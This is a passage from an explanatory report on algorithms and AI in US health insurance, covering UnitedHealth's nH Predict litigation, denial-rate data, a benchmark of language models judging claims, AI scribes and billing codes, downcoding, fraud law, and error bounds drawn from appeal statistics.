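The patients suing UnitedHealth make similar allegations in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). They say the company disciplined or fired staff who departed from the predictions, and that it cut off most of the named patients after 8 to 19 days.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff and families prepare for a patient's discharge, such as by arranging home care. The company says its care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. It says only physicians can deny care, and that they review each patient individually without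 relying on the tool. The dispute is unresolved. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) reported in September 2026 that the case had survived a major challenge and that the company had been forced to turn over internal information.

Patients and their advocates told KFF Health News that insurers often stopped paying on the date nH Predict had forecast, which they found suspicious. UnitedHealth Group's account could explain this. The company says coordinators use the tool to help set the date of a patient's next review. If a forecast of 16.6 days leads to a review on day 17, any denial will also come on day 17, even if a conscientious doctor bases it on the evidence. This explanation is more innocent than STAT's, but the forecast still has some influence, because a patient with a short one has to justify her stay sooner.

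### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The staff also collected the insurers' denial rates for prior authorization requests for each type of care after a hospital stay. Insurers don't have to publish these rates.

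| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, all three together | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
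| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare refused about 3,000 requests for skilled nursing in 2019 and about 34,000 in 2022. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the increase was not visible in its published figures.

The patients' lawyers attribute the rise to naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing roughly fits, since UnitedHealthcare began moving this care to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year under its management. But according to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth had been doing some of this work for UnitedHealthcare since July 2019, so none of the four years is a clean baseline.

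There are bigger problems with blaming the tool. The rates are for requests to enter a facility, but most of the named patients lost coverage after they had entered one. Denials also rose steeply at rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. These facilities account for about 40% of the extra denials, based on the Senate's figures. Humana, a naviHealth client since 2017, denied a slightly smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019.

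Other evidence suggests that the tool played a part. According to a naviHealth presentation from January 2022, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it meant that the tool decided admissions. But in its later court filing, the company said that coordinators had not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization "since May 2023", which suggests that they did use it before then, in the years the table covers.

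A higher denial rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, either. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different program, which separated requests it could approve automatically from those that needed a person. According to an internal committee's minutes, reviewers worked faster with the program and denied more requests. The minutes attribute the extra denials to "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning overlooked reasons against coverage. If so, the program was preventing wrongful approvals, but it may also have made reviewers quicker to refuse. An outside doctor could settle this by re-reviewing a sample of the files, as Meta does with posts it has removed, but the subcommittee's report doesn't describe such a check.

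Something clearly changed at UnitedHealthcare, and handing this care to naviHealth is a plausible reason, but no one has proven how much nH Predict itself contributed. The subcommittee's staff called the data troubling whether software or people had made the decisions.

### Language models: InsClaimBench

A language model can read the whole chart, so it should avoid PxDx's limitation of using only codes. But it must then apply a long list of conditions correctly. *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tests how well models do this.

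Claims experts and a language model first broke policies and insurance laws down into small rules, each with a true-or-false answer. One rule might cover whether a customer told the insurer the truth, and another whether a false answer was deliberate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, then wrote fictional claim files in which every rule had a known answer, and the experts' formulas turned those answers into the correct decision and payout. This produced 3,780 cases in auto, property and health insurance.

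Six models judged each rule separately, then decided whether the claim was payable and, if so, how much the insurer owed. Four human experts did the same for about a tenth of the case families. The fourth column of figures in the table is calculated from the third, assuming that errors are independent.

| | Payout decisions right | The same, medical claims only | Single rules right | All rules in a case right, if errors were independent | All rules in a case right, observed |
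|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.1% | 73.5% | 95.5% | 35% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 70.2% | 94.6% | 28% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.5% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 76.6% | 71.8% | 91.9% | 14% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 69.9% | 89.3% | 7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.2% | 65.1% | 91.5% | 13% | 15.0% |
| Human experts (sample) | 96.8% | – | 94.0% | 24% | 92.5% |

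The models decided between 74% and 80% of all claims correctly, and between 65% and 74% of medical claims. When the amount also had to be correct, their accuracy fell to between 48% and 73%.

Small error rates on individual rules add up when a case has many rules. The average case has about 23, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly. If errors are independent, the probability of getting all 23 right is about 35% (0.955^23), close to the observed 36.9%. With 99% accuracy per rule, it would be 79%. To get every rule right in 95% of cases, a model would need about 99.8% accuracy per rule.

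The calculation also comes fairly close for Gemini and Qwen3.5-27B, but its results are far too low for the other three models. This is probably because their mistakes cluster in certain cases, which leaves more cases free of mistakes than if the same number were spread out. For example, DeepSeek's model got one property insurance rule wrong 77% of the time, which caused errors in many property cases but no medical ones.

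The experts judged single rules slightly less accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet they got every rule right in 92.5% of cases. Both figures can be correct only if the experts got about four out of five rules wrong in the few cases where they made any mistake. That could happen if an expert misread an entire file, but it is strange enough that their 97% score on payout decisions is probably safer to use.

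Models often misjudge a rule but still reach the right payout decision. This happened in 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Failing one rule is enough for a claim to be refused, so a model that misjudges a second rule may still reach the correct answer. But if the denial letter gives the wrong reason, the patient's doctor will waste time sending evidence on the wrong point.

The researchers also made pairs of files that differed in only a few selected facts. In some pairs, the change should have reversed a broader judgment, such as whether the policy covered the event. When a model judged the original file correctly, it still got the altered one wrong 29% to 40% of the time. In Dana's case, that would be like adding a line about her knee locking and getting the same refusal.

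These scores probably overstate how much worse the models are than the experts. The experts had the text of the rules, while the models had to make the payout decision without it. Much stronger models than these six were also available by December 2026. Still, four of the six are small or "flash" versions built for speed and low cost, and an insurer with millions of claims could well choose something similar.

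Real claims are harder than these fictional ones in one respect, because real files have missing pages and notes that contradict each other. Using a model to write the files seems to have mattered less. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write them instead, no model's score for any type of insurance moved by more than 1.1 percentage points. The rules are a bigger obstacle to applying the results in the United States. Few US health plans may reject a customer over a past illness, so whether the customer disclosed it rarely matters.

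### Learning from past denials

A system built from an insurer's past decisions will reproduce the errors in them. CVS developed a model to estimate how likely its staff were to approve an admission, and trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that CVS counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that its staff thought they should deny. This measure treated the staff's decisions as correct, so if they had been wrongly refusing nursing care for years, a model that approved it would have looked faulty.

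When nobody appeals a wrongful denial, it stays in the insurer's data as a correct decision. Patients appealed fewer than one in ten of the requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's sorting program used a service's current denial rate as one factor in deciding whether to approve requests for it automatically, so a service that the company had often refused could keep getting more scrutiny for that reason alone.

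Forecasts of length of stay can drift in the same way. If the insurer pays for at most 17 days and everyone leaves when payment ends, the average stay for the ten imaginary patients falls from 16.6 days to 13.5. If those shortened stays go into the database, the next ten patients get a forecast of 13.5 days. If the insurer then pays for at most 14 days, the average falls to 12.5, even though patients are recovering no faster. There is no public evidence that this has happened with nH Predict, and a careful developer would exclude stays that ended in a denial.

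A list of accepted diagnoses also has this weakness if the insurer compiled it from claims it paid in the past. So does a language model that an insurer has tuned on its old denial letters.

### Missing records

PxDx compares codes, nH Predict matches patients on a limited set of facts, and a language model can use only the pages someone has uploaded. All three can produce a confident answer from an incomplete file.

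In 2021 UnitedHealthcare approved a tool that points reviewers to the important evidence in a patient's records. In tests it saved six to ten minutes per request. When committee members asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. This check is a reasonable safeguard against misleading evidence, but it won't reveal evidence the tool missed. Reviewers might otherwise have spent the saved time looking for that evidence.

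The way insurers ask for information can also make gaps in the file more likely. In April 2022, naviHealth gave its telephone staff a script of questions for providers, with the warning "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers". The company had a fair reason, since coaching would let providers say whatever gets a patient admitted. But a hospital nurse who doesn't know that the stairs in a patient's home matter may never mention them.

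### Patients with thinner records

People with little money, unstable insurance or no doctor nearby are more likely to have incomplete medical records. Suppose Dana has seen the same doctor for ten years, while another woman with the same injury goes to a different urgent care clinic each time. Dana's chart records the locking knee, the failed exercises and the earlier sprain, but the other woman's has only "knee pain, advised rest". Every kind of software described here would treat the other woman's case as weaker, and so might a human reviewer.

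Historical data can also make patients who left care for lack of money look like patients who recovered quickly. Medicare rules require a copayment after the first 20 days in a skilled nursing facility, so some patients probably go home around then because they can't afford to stay. A model trained on lengths of stay would count them as quick to recover and forecast shorter stays for people like them.

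How much this affects insurers' decisions is unknown. The Senate staff compared insurers and types of facility, not groups of patients. Starting in 2025, federal rules required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish a yearly analysis of how prior authorization affects members with low incomes or disabilities. But that analysis combines all services, so it could hide a large gap in nursing care, much as UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate hid its refusals of nursing care.

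### What insurers save by denying

CVS's estimates show why an insurer might set its software to approve sparingly. In October 2022 the company calculated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. At those rates, one wrongful approval would cost as much as nearly 150 automatic approvals save.

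CVS tested its approval model at two settings. The first approved more requests, made "mistakes" in 2.1% of cases and lost the company over $400,000. The second, more cautious setting made them in 1.5% of cases and saved $3.6 million, and CVS focused on it. CVS didn't put the model to use until 2023, and then only for skilled nursing. At both settings, requests the model didn't approve went to CVS staff, so the model itself denied none. But as Senate staff describe the calculation, it counted wrongful approvals as a loss and left out the harm to patients whom CVS staff then wrongly refused.

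Insurers can respond to these incentives without software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of care in the table above, rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. In late 2021, the company held training sessions that stressed to reviewers how much these hospitals cost. The investigators found nothing to show whether predictive software played any part.

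Software makes it easier to be selective about which errors to fix. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify the cases that patients were likely to appeal. One member wrote that the goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", which would be good for everybody if the company did it for every request. If it took extra care only where it expected an appeal, fewer patients would appeal and fewer appeals would succeed, but people too ill or too discouraged to appeal would still be wrongly denied.

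## What goes wrong when billing and coding are automated?

An insurer's software works from the notes and codes that a provider sends, and providers increasingly use software to write them. The insurer may wrongly refuse a claim if the provider's software leaves something out, or pay too much if the software adds something.

### From a conversation to a price

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes how a large academic health network uses Abridge, a popular AI scribe. Speech recognition turns the recorded visit into a transcript. A second program drafts the note from the transcript and the patient's earlier notes and existing diagnoses. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it. While reviewing, the doctor can click on a sentence to see which part of the conversation it came from. Doctors left 80–90% of the AI's text unchanged.

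A person or another program then chooses the codes. An office visit has a level from 1 to 5, which depends on either the time it took or the difficulty of the doctor's decisions. Difficulty depends on the problems the doctor dealt with, the information the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. To qualify for a level based on difficulty, a visit has to reach that level on two of the three.

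Suppose Dana sees her doctor about her blood pressure, which is under control, and the doctor renews her prescription. Managing a prescription counts as moderate risk, but one stable chronic illness counts as a low-level problem, so this is a level 3 visit. Now suppose the note also records that the doctor asked about her asthma, found it stable and kept her on the same inhaler. Two stable chronic illnesses count as a moderate problem, so the visit moves up to level 4.

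Medicare prices the visit in "relative value units". In 2026 it pays most doctors $33.40 per unit.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for the doctor's work | 1.30 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Payment for that work | $43 | $64 | $94 |

The sentence about asthma is therefore worth $21, and somewhat more in practice because the full fee also covers rent, staff and malpractice insurance. The higher price is correct if the doctor asked about the asthma. If the scribe picked it up from an old note, Dana and her insurer are overpaying, but the claim looks the same.

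An insurer usually pays a hospital a fixed amount for a patient's whole stay, based on the group of similar cases the stay belongs to. A secondary diagnosis such as anemia can move the stay into a group with a higher payment, and hospitals use software to search charts and lab results for such diagnoses.

### Mistakes in the note

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial scribe products to measure how often they make errors. Many of the patients were actors, and none of the consultations came from live use of the scribes. One AI model looked for errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a panel of models then tried to refute each error it found. At least one error survived in 31% of the notes, or 25% when invented names and dates were excluded. A scribe connected to the patient's record might well avoid inventing those. Two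 clinicians, one of them an author, checked samples of the surviving errors and agreed with 32 out of 33.

Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. In another consultation, a clinician suggested a treatment and then took it back, but two scribes recorded the treatment as given.

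Only some of these errors affect the bill. An invented examination could seriously mislead the next doctor, but since 2021 examination findings have counted for little in setting the billing level of an office visit. An invented treatment adds more to the bill if the provider charges for it.

Scribes also leave things out. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of notes, and in several earlier audits omissions made up more than half of all errors. If the scribe misses the conversation about Dana's asthma, her doctor loses $21 and her chart is less useful. Underbilling like this can offset overbilling elsewhere, so a hospital could have thousands of wrong bills and still collect about the right total.

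The 31% is a rough error rate. When the researchers gave one of their models a lenient standard of proof instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. The paper also cites a scribe vendor's comparison in which 20% of doctors' notes contained invented material, compared with 31% of AI notes for the same visits.

### Codes that the record doesn't support

The clearest example of doubtful coding involves anemia after childbirth. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They separated hospitals where this diagnosis had become much more common from the rest, and used blood transfusions as a rough check on whether more patients were really anemic.

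| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals with fast-growing rates started at about half the rate of the others, so part of the increase may come from recording a condition they used to under-record. But their rates rose well above those of the other hospitals, which catching up can't explain. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, since many anemic mothers need only iron.

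One of the insurers audited a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded for anemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5% of admissions had anemia that justified the code, and most of the increase came from incorrect coding. The insurer chose an extreme case and used its own reviewers, so the audit is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

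It's also unclear how much AI contributed to the increase. The study relies on timing, since the codes rose while hospitals were buying these tools, and it didn't compare hospitals that used AI coding with those that didn't. Still, an eightfold increase in two years looks more like the result of a new program or policy than of many doctors independently changing their habits.

A faulty template could have the same effect. Suppose a health system has a million office visits a year and its scribe adds "chronic conditions reviewed" to every note. If that wrongly raises one visit in 20 from level 3 to level 4, and the difference is $40, the health system overcharges by $2 million a year. Each of those 50,000 bills looks normal, so the mistake shows up only when someone compares the overall mix of codes before and after the template changed.

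Billing software can also send the same bill twice, for example if it doesn't receive a confirmation and tries again. Insurers' software easily catches exact copies, but it may let the second bill through if the date or the code is slightly different.

### Why few people complain about overpayments

Suppose the payment for Dana's visit is $40 too high. Her 20% share of that is $8, and everyone else in the plan covers the other $32. If she pays a flat fee per visit instead, she doesn't lose anything directly. To notice the error, she would have to get the visit note and know the rules about chronic illnesses. Her doctor has been paid and may not know that the code is wrong, and the insurer has a code that looks valid but no chart to check it against.

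A wrongful denial is much easier to notice than an overpayment, so complaints are a poor way to compare the two kinds of error. Even a very large number of small overpayments might produce no complaints.

### Do scribes raise bills?

AI scribes probably increase how much doctors bill, though the best evidence suggests that the effect on office visits is modest. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco, comparing the change in billing among 698 doctors who got a scribe with the change among 867 who didn't use one. Doctors with scribes billed an extra 0.04 units per visit, or about $1.30 at 2025 Medicare rates, and each brought in about $3,044 more over a year.

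According to UCSF, weekly billing rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8% among doctors who used a scribe, so roughly half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit. Insurers didn't deny a larger share of these doctors' claims, which the university takes as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, but it could also mean that insurers weren't checking them closely. The researchers didn't check whether the higher codes were right. Doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

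Aslim and colleagues partly avoid the volunteer problem because the 1,868 doctors they studied got access to Abridge at different times. They found a bigger effect, about 35 extra units of work per doctor each month. They report this as a 21% increase, but it is about 15% of the average they give, 226.8 units. Doctors also had five or six more visits a month and billed about three more visits at levels 4 and 5.

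The paper, which thanks Abridge for administrative support, concludes that the doctors were doing more real clinical work and not just coding more aggressively, but its numbers don't settle this. At many health systems more than half of visits are already at level 4 or 5, so five or six ordinary extra visits would include about three at those levels anyway. The extra visits also can't explain the whole 35-unit increase, because even six level 5 visits with existing patients would add only 17 units.

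An older rise in billing levels makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of existing patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But much of this period came before scribes were common, the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, and the study has no comparison group.

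Vendor reports tend to show larger gains. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites one hospital system that earned an extra $1,004 per provider each month, about four times the UCSF figure. That number comes from a report on one vendor's product, and a vendor has little reason to publicize disappointing results.

Effects on hospital stays could be larger. Holmgren told Healthcare Brew that office visits are "not the moneymaker" for big health systems. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association put the cost of AI-backed billing to its plans at about $942 million over two years. But labor and supplies account for more of the growth in health costs than AI does, according to Fortune (2026).

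### Inflated bills or fuller records?

Insurers see the higher codes as inflation, but hospitals and billing companies say they are finally recording work that doctors always did. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions and understate how complicated a decision was. A spokesman for HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, similarly said the Blue Cross study confuses more accurate records with "aggressive coding".

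The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is aging and easier cases have moved to outpatient clinics. This is a reasonable explanation for a slow national rise but a poor one for what happened with anemia, since mothers at one group of hospitals can't have aged much faster than those at another.

Both sides are probably right about some of the notes. Comparing the codes with what happened during the visit would show how many, and this is easier now that scribes record the visit. Trilliant Health argues that insurers who suspect fraud could simply check. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied kept its recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so an auditor who arrived a year later would find just the signed note. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing random samples of audio with the notes, which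 a hospital would have to do before the recordings are deleted.

Even if every new code is correct, spending still goes up. Insurers and Medicare set their prices when notes left a lot out, and now apply them to more complete notes. One insurer told the Peterson Health Technology Institute that costs "will explode unless we bring prices down". If so, the problem is the price of a visit, because paying a correct level 4 claim is not a wrongful approval.

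### When insurers want more codes

Medicare Advantage insurers can gain when their members' records list more diagnoses. The government pays a plan more for members who are likely to need expensive care, which it estimates partly from their recorded diagnoses. Suppose it pays $12,000 a year for an average member. If a newly recorded diagnosis raises Dana's mother's expected costs by 20%, her plan receives another $2,400, even if it spends no more on her care. Her doctor gets a share only if the contract with the plan provides for one.

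AI scribes can add to these payments. Dai and colleagues cite a Virginia health system that, according to Abridge, recorded 14% more diagnoses that count toward the payments per visit after it adopted the company's scribe. But insurers were finding extra diagnoses long before AI scribes, by reviewing old charts and sending staff to members' homes. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate from Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding, or billing for more than the record justifies, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

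The hospitals' complaint that insurers "want it both ways" is fair, because an insurer can tell the government that its members are very sick and then tell the members' doctors that the visits were simple.

Medicare reduces payments to all plans to offset the extra coding. A plan that records only well-supported diagnoses gets the same cut, so it has a reason to start looking for more diagnoses.

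### Automatic cuts

Outside Medicare Advantage, and often within it, insurers still pay doctors by the visit and want visits coded at lower levels. Some have begun downcoding, or paying a claim as if it had a lower code. In October 2025, Cigna started reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the original, according to Dai and colleagues. Other insurers look for doctors who bill more high-level visits than their peers. Advisory Board (2026) puts the average difference in payment at about $50.

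Suppose an insurer receives 100 level 4 claims, and 20 of them should have been level 3. If it lowers all 100 to level 3, saving $50 on each, it corrects 20 wrongful approvals and creates 80 partial wrongful denials. Of the $5,000 it saves, $4,000 is owed to doctors who billed correctly.

Targeting doctors with unusual billing should improve those odds, but some doctors bill for many complex visits because they have many complicated patients. An insurer can try to compare doctors whose patients are equally sick. It judges how sick they are largely from the diagnoses on their claims, so a doctor who writes brief notes may seem to charge a lot for treating healthy people. The Peterson Health Technology Institute worries that cuts will fall hardest on practices that never bought a scribe, which tend to be small, rural or independent. Those practices would lose money because others billed more.

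A doctor can contest a payment cut by sending the clinical notes, and the American Hospital Association says insurers often reverse the cut. But recovering $50 may not cover the staff time for an appeal, at least until software writes the appeals as well. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their downcoding policies after doctors and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

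Providers also have software that predicts insurers' decisions. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, built a program that estimates the chance of a denial and tests which changes would lower it. On made-up claims, the program was right 80% of the time when it predicted a denial, and it identified 76% of all denials. The changes it tests are legitimate, such as getting prior authorization first. An unscrupulous biller could use the same method to find out which diagnosis code gets a claim paid.

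Each side then has a reason to buy better software because the other side has bought it. Dai and colleagues expect the early gains from scribes to shrink as insurers cut their payment rates. Practices that adopt scribes late could miss those gains and still be paid the lower rates.

### When a wrong code breaks the law

The False Claims Act is the main US law against overbilling the government, including through federal programs such as Medicare and Medicaid. A provider violates it only by submitting a false claim "knowingly", so a wrong code alone isn't enough. "Knowingly" means the provider knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. In a 2023 case against SuperValu, a company that ran pharmacies, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should look at what the defendant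 believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed.

This definition works fairly well for software. A clinic whose scribe makes an unexpected mistake has not knowingly submitted a false claim. A hospital does so knowingly if it learns from an audit that most of its anemia codes are wrong and keeps sending them. A doctor who signs hundreds of notes without reading them falls between these cases, and a court might well call that reckless. Leaving 80–90% of the text unchanged doesn't prove that a doctor didn't read it, because accurate text doesn't need changing. The vendor may also be liable if it knowingly causes customers to submit false claims, but that doesn't excuse a provider that knew about the problem.

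A provider can break the law by knowingly keeping a Medicare overpayment, even if the original claim was an honest error. Once it has identified the overpayment, it generally has 60 days to return the money, with extra time if it needs to investigate.

The penalties are three times the government's loss, plus more than $14,000 for each false claim. If the faulty template's 50,000 inflated bills had gone to Medicare, and the health system had known they were inflated, the $2 million overcharge could in theory have led to penalties of over $700 million. Fear of such cases may also cause errors, since Trilliant Health suggests that some doctors have underbilled to stay clear of the Act.

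Private insurers can't use the False Claims Act to recover their own money. They have to rely on their contracts with providers and on state fraud laws. The anemia codes that Blue Cross objected to were on commercial claims, so they would not normally lead to a case under the Act.

The large recent settlements concern diagnoses in Medicare Advantage. Kaiser Permanente, which runs both insurance plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million over government allegations that it searched patients' records for diagnoses it had not yet submitted and then pressed doctors to add them to their notes, sometimes months after the visit. Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million in March 2026 over separate allegations about its coding. Because both companies settled, neither case produced a ruling on how carefully a provider must check the codes its software suggests.

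## How many denials are wrong, and what can appeal results show?

The best-known figure about insurers' mistakes is the "90% error rate" attributed to nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for forecasting nursing facility stays. It comes from patients who are suing UnitedHealth. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company knew about this error rate and used the tool anyway. The complaint bases the number on an allegation that the company or a federal administrative law judge reverses more than 90% of denials.

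That is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that an insurer or outside reviewer reverses in full or in part. The lawyers assert it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. A naviHealth spokesperson quoted in The Hospitalist said the suit has no merit. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August 2026 over which defenses UnitedHealth could raise.

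An overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so even a proven 90% rate would not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal, and 90 of them win. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if the insurer was right about all 900 patients who didn't appeal, to 99%, if it was wrong about all of them.

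Appealed denials are unlikely to be typical of all denials. Doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal when the case is strong, which pushes the overturn rate on appeals above the error rate for all denials. But some of the strongest cases may belong to patients who are too ill to appeal, which would lower the overturn rate.

The complaint adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Its footnote cites a study of marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage. If the figure did apply to nH Predict, appeals would identify fewer than two wrong denials in every 1,000 denials (0.2% × 90%), and nobody would know how many of the rest were wrong.

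### A minimum error rate

Appeal results can still show that at least a certain share of decisions were wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, works out this minimum for content moderation. It has no data on how any platform performs.

If a company reverses a decision because it was wrong, that is one wrong decision. The company can't have made fewer wrong decisions than it has admitted to. Suppose it made D decisions and reversed R of them on appeal, and that a share e of those reversals were not admissions of error (a goodwill gesture, for example). Then:

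share of decisions that were wrong ≥ (1 − e) × R / D

In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 on appeal. If every reversal corrects an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If a fifth of the reversals don't, the minimum is 3.8%.

The minimum is correct no matter who appeals. If only people with strong cases appeal, the formula misses the wrong decisions among everyone else, so the minimum is lower than it could be but still correct. The usual objection to appeals data, that the people who appeal aren't representative, is a good objection only when the data is used as an estimate.

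The reversals have to come from the same decisions that the company is counting. Annual totals may not match exactly, since an insurer can decide an appeal in January about a denial from December, but this shouldn't matter much when the numbers change slowly from year to year.

### The minimum for insurers

For insurers, R / D is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those. That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9.3% of all denials.

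HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, collected more detailed figures for June 2024 from 19 insurers that cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members. These insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. According to *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), patients and providers appealed 2,445 of these denials and the insurers overturned 2,313, which gives a minimum error rate of 17% across all the denials.

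The table adds the inspector general's figures for two more expensive kinds of care, from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the marketplace figures from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Minimum share of denials that were wrong, if e is zero |
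|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after care, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

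Appealed denials of nursing care were overturned nearly three times as often as appealed denials of long-term hospital care. But patients appealed twice as large a share of the hospital denials, so the minimum error rates, meaning overturned denials as a share of all denials, are much closer. The real error rates could be far apart or nearly the same.

### Why the marketplace figure means so little

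A minimum error rate of 0.1% is nearly worthless as evidence that few denials are wrong, because Marketplace customers appealed only about 263,000 of 85 million denials. Even if insurers had reversed all of those, the minimum would have been only 0.3%. The data are just as consistent with an error rate of 50% as with one of 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues call a group of decisions "unexamined, not clean" when such a check finds no errors in it.

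(KFF's counts of appeals and upheld denials imply an overturn rate of 37%, not 34%. The government hides counts below 10, which may explain the gap. The minimum is about 0.1% either way.)

The reasons that marketplace insurers give for their denials help to explain why so few people appeal.

| Reason | Share of reasons given |
|---|---|
| "Other" | 36% |
| Administrative | 25% |
| Excluded service | 13% |
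| No prior authorization or referral | 9% |
| Not medically necessary | 5% |

Smaller categories, such as claims for people the plan doesn't cover, make up the rest. KFF counts reasons rather than claims, and one claim can have several.

Administrative reasons include duplicate claims. If the imaging center bills twice for Dana's scan, her insurer should refuse the second bill, and nobody will appeal. If the center misspells her name, it will correct the claim and resend it. Once the insurer pays, KFF no longer counts the first refusal as a denial. So the appeal rate is low partly because some refusals were right and many mistakes are fixed without an appeal. But the largest category of reasons is "other", which could include almost anything.

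Insurers also seem to use the categories differently. Missing authorizations or referrals made up 97% of the reasons Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona gave for denials, while medical necessity made up 38% of those Molina Healthcare of Mississippi gave. A regulator couldn't use these figures to identify the insurers with the worst medical judgment.

### When an appeal brings new evidence

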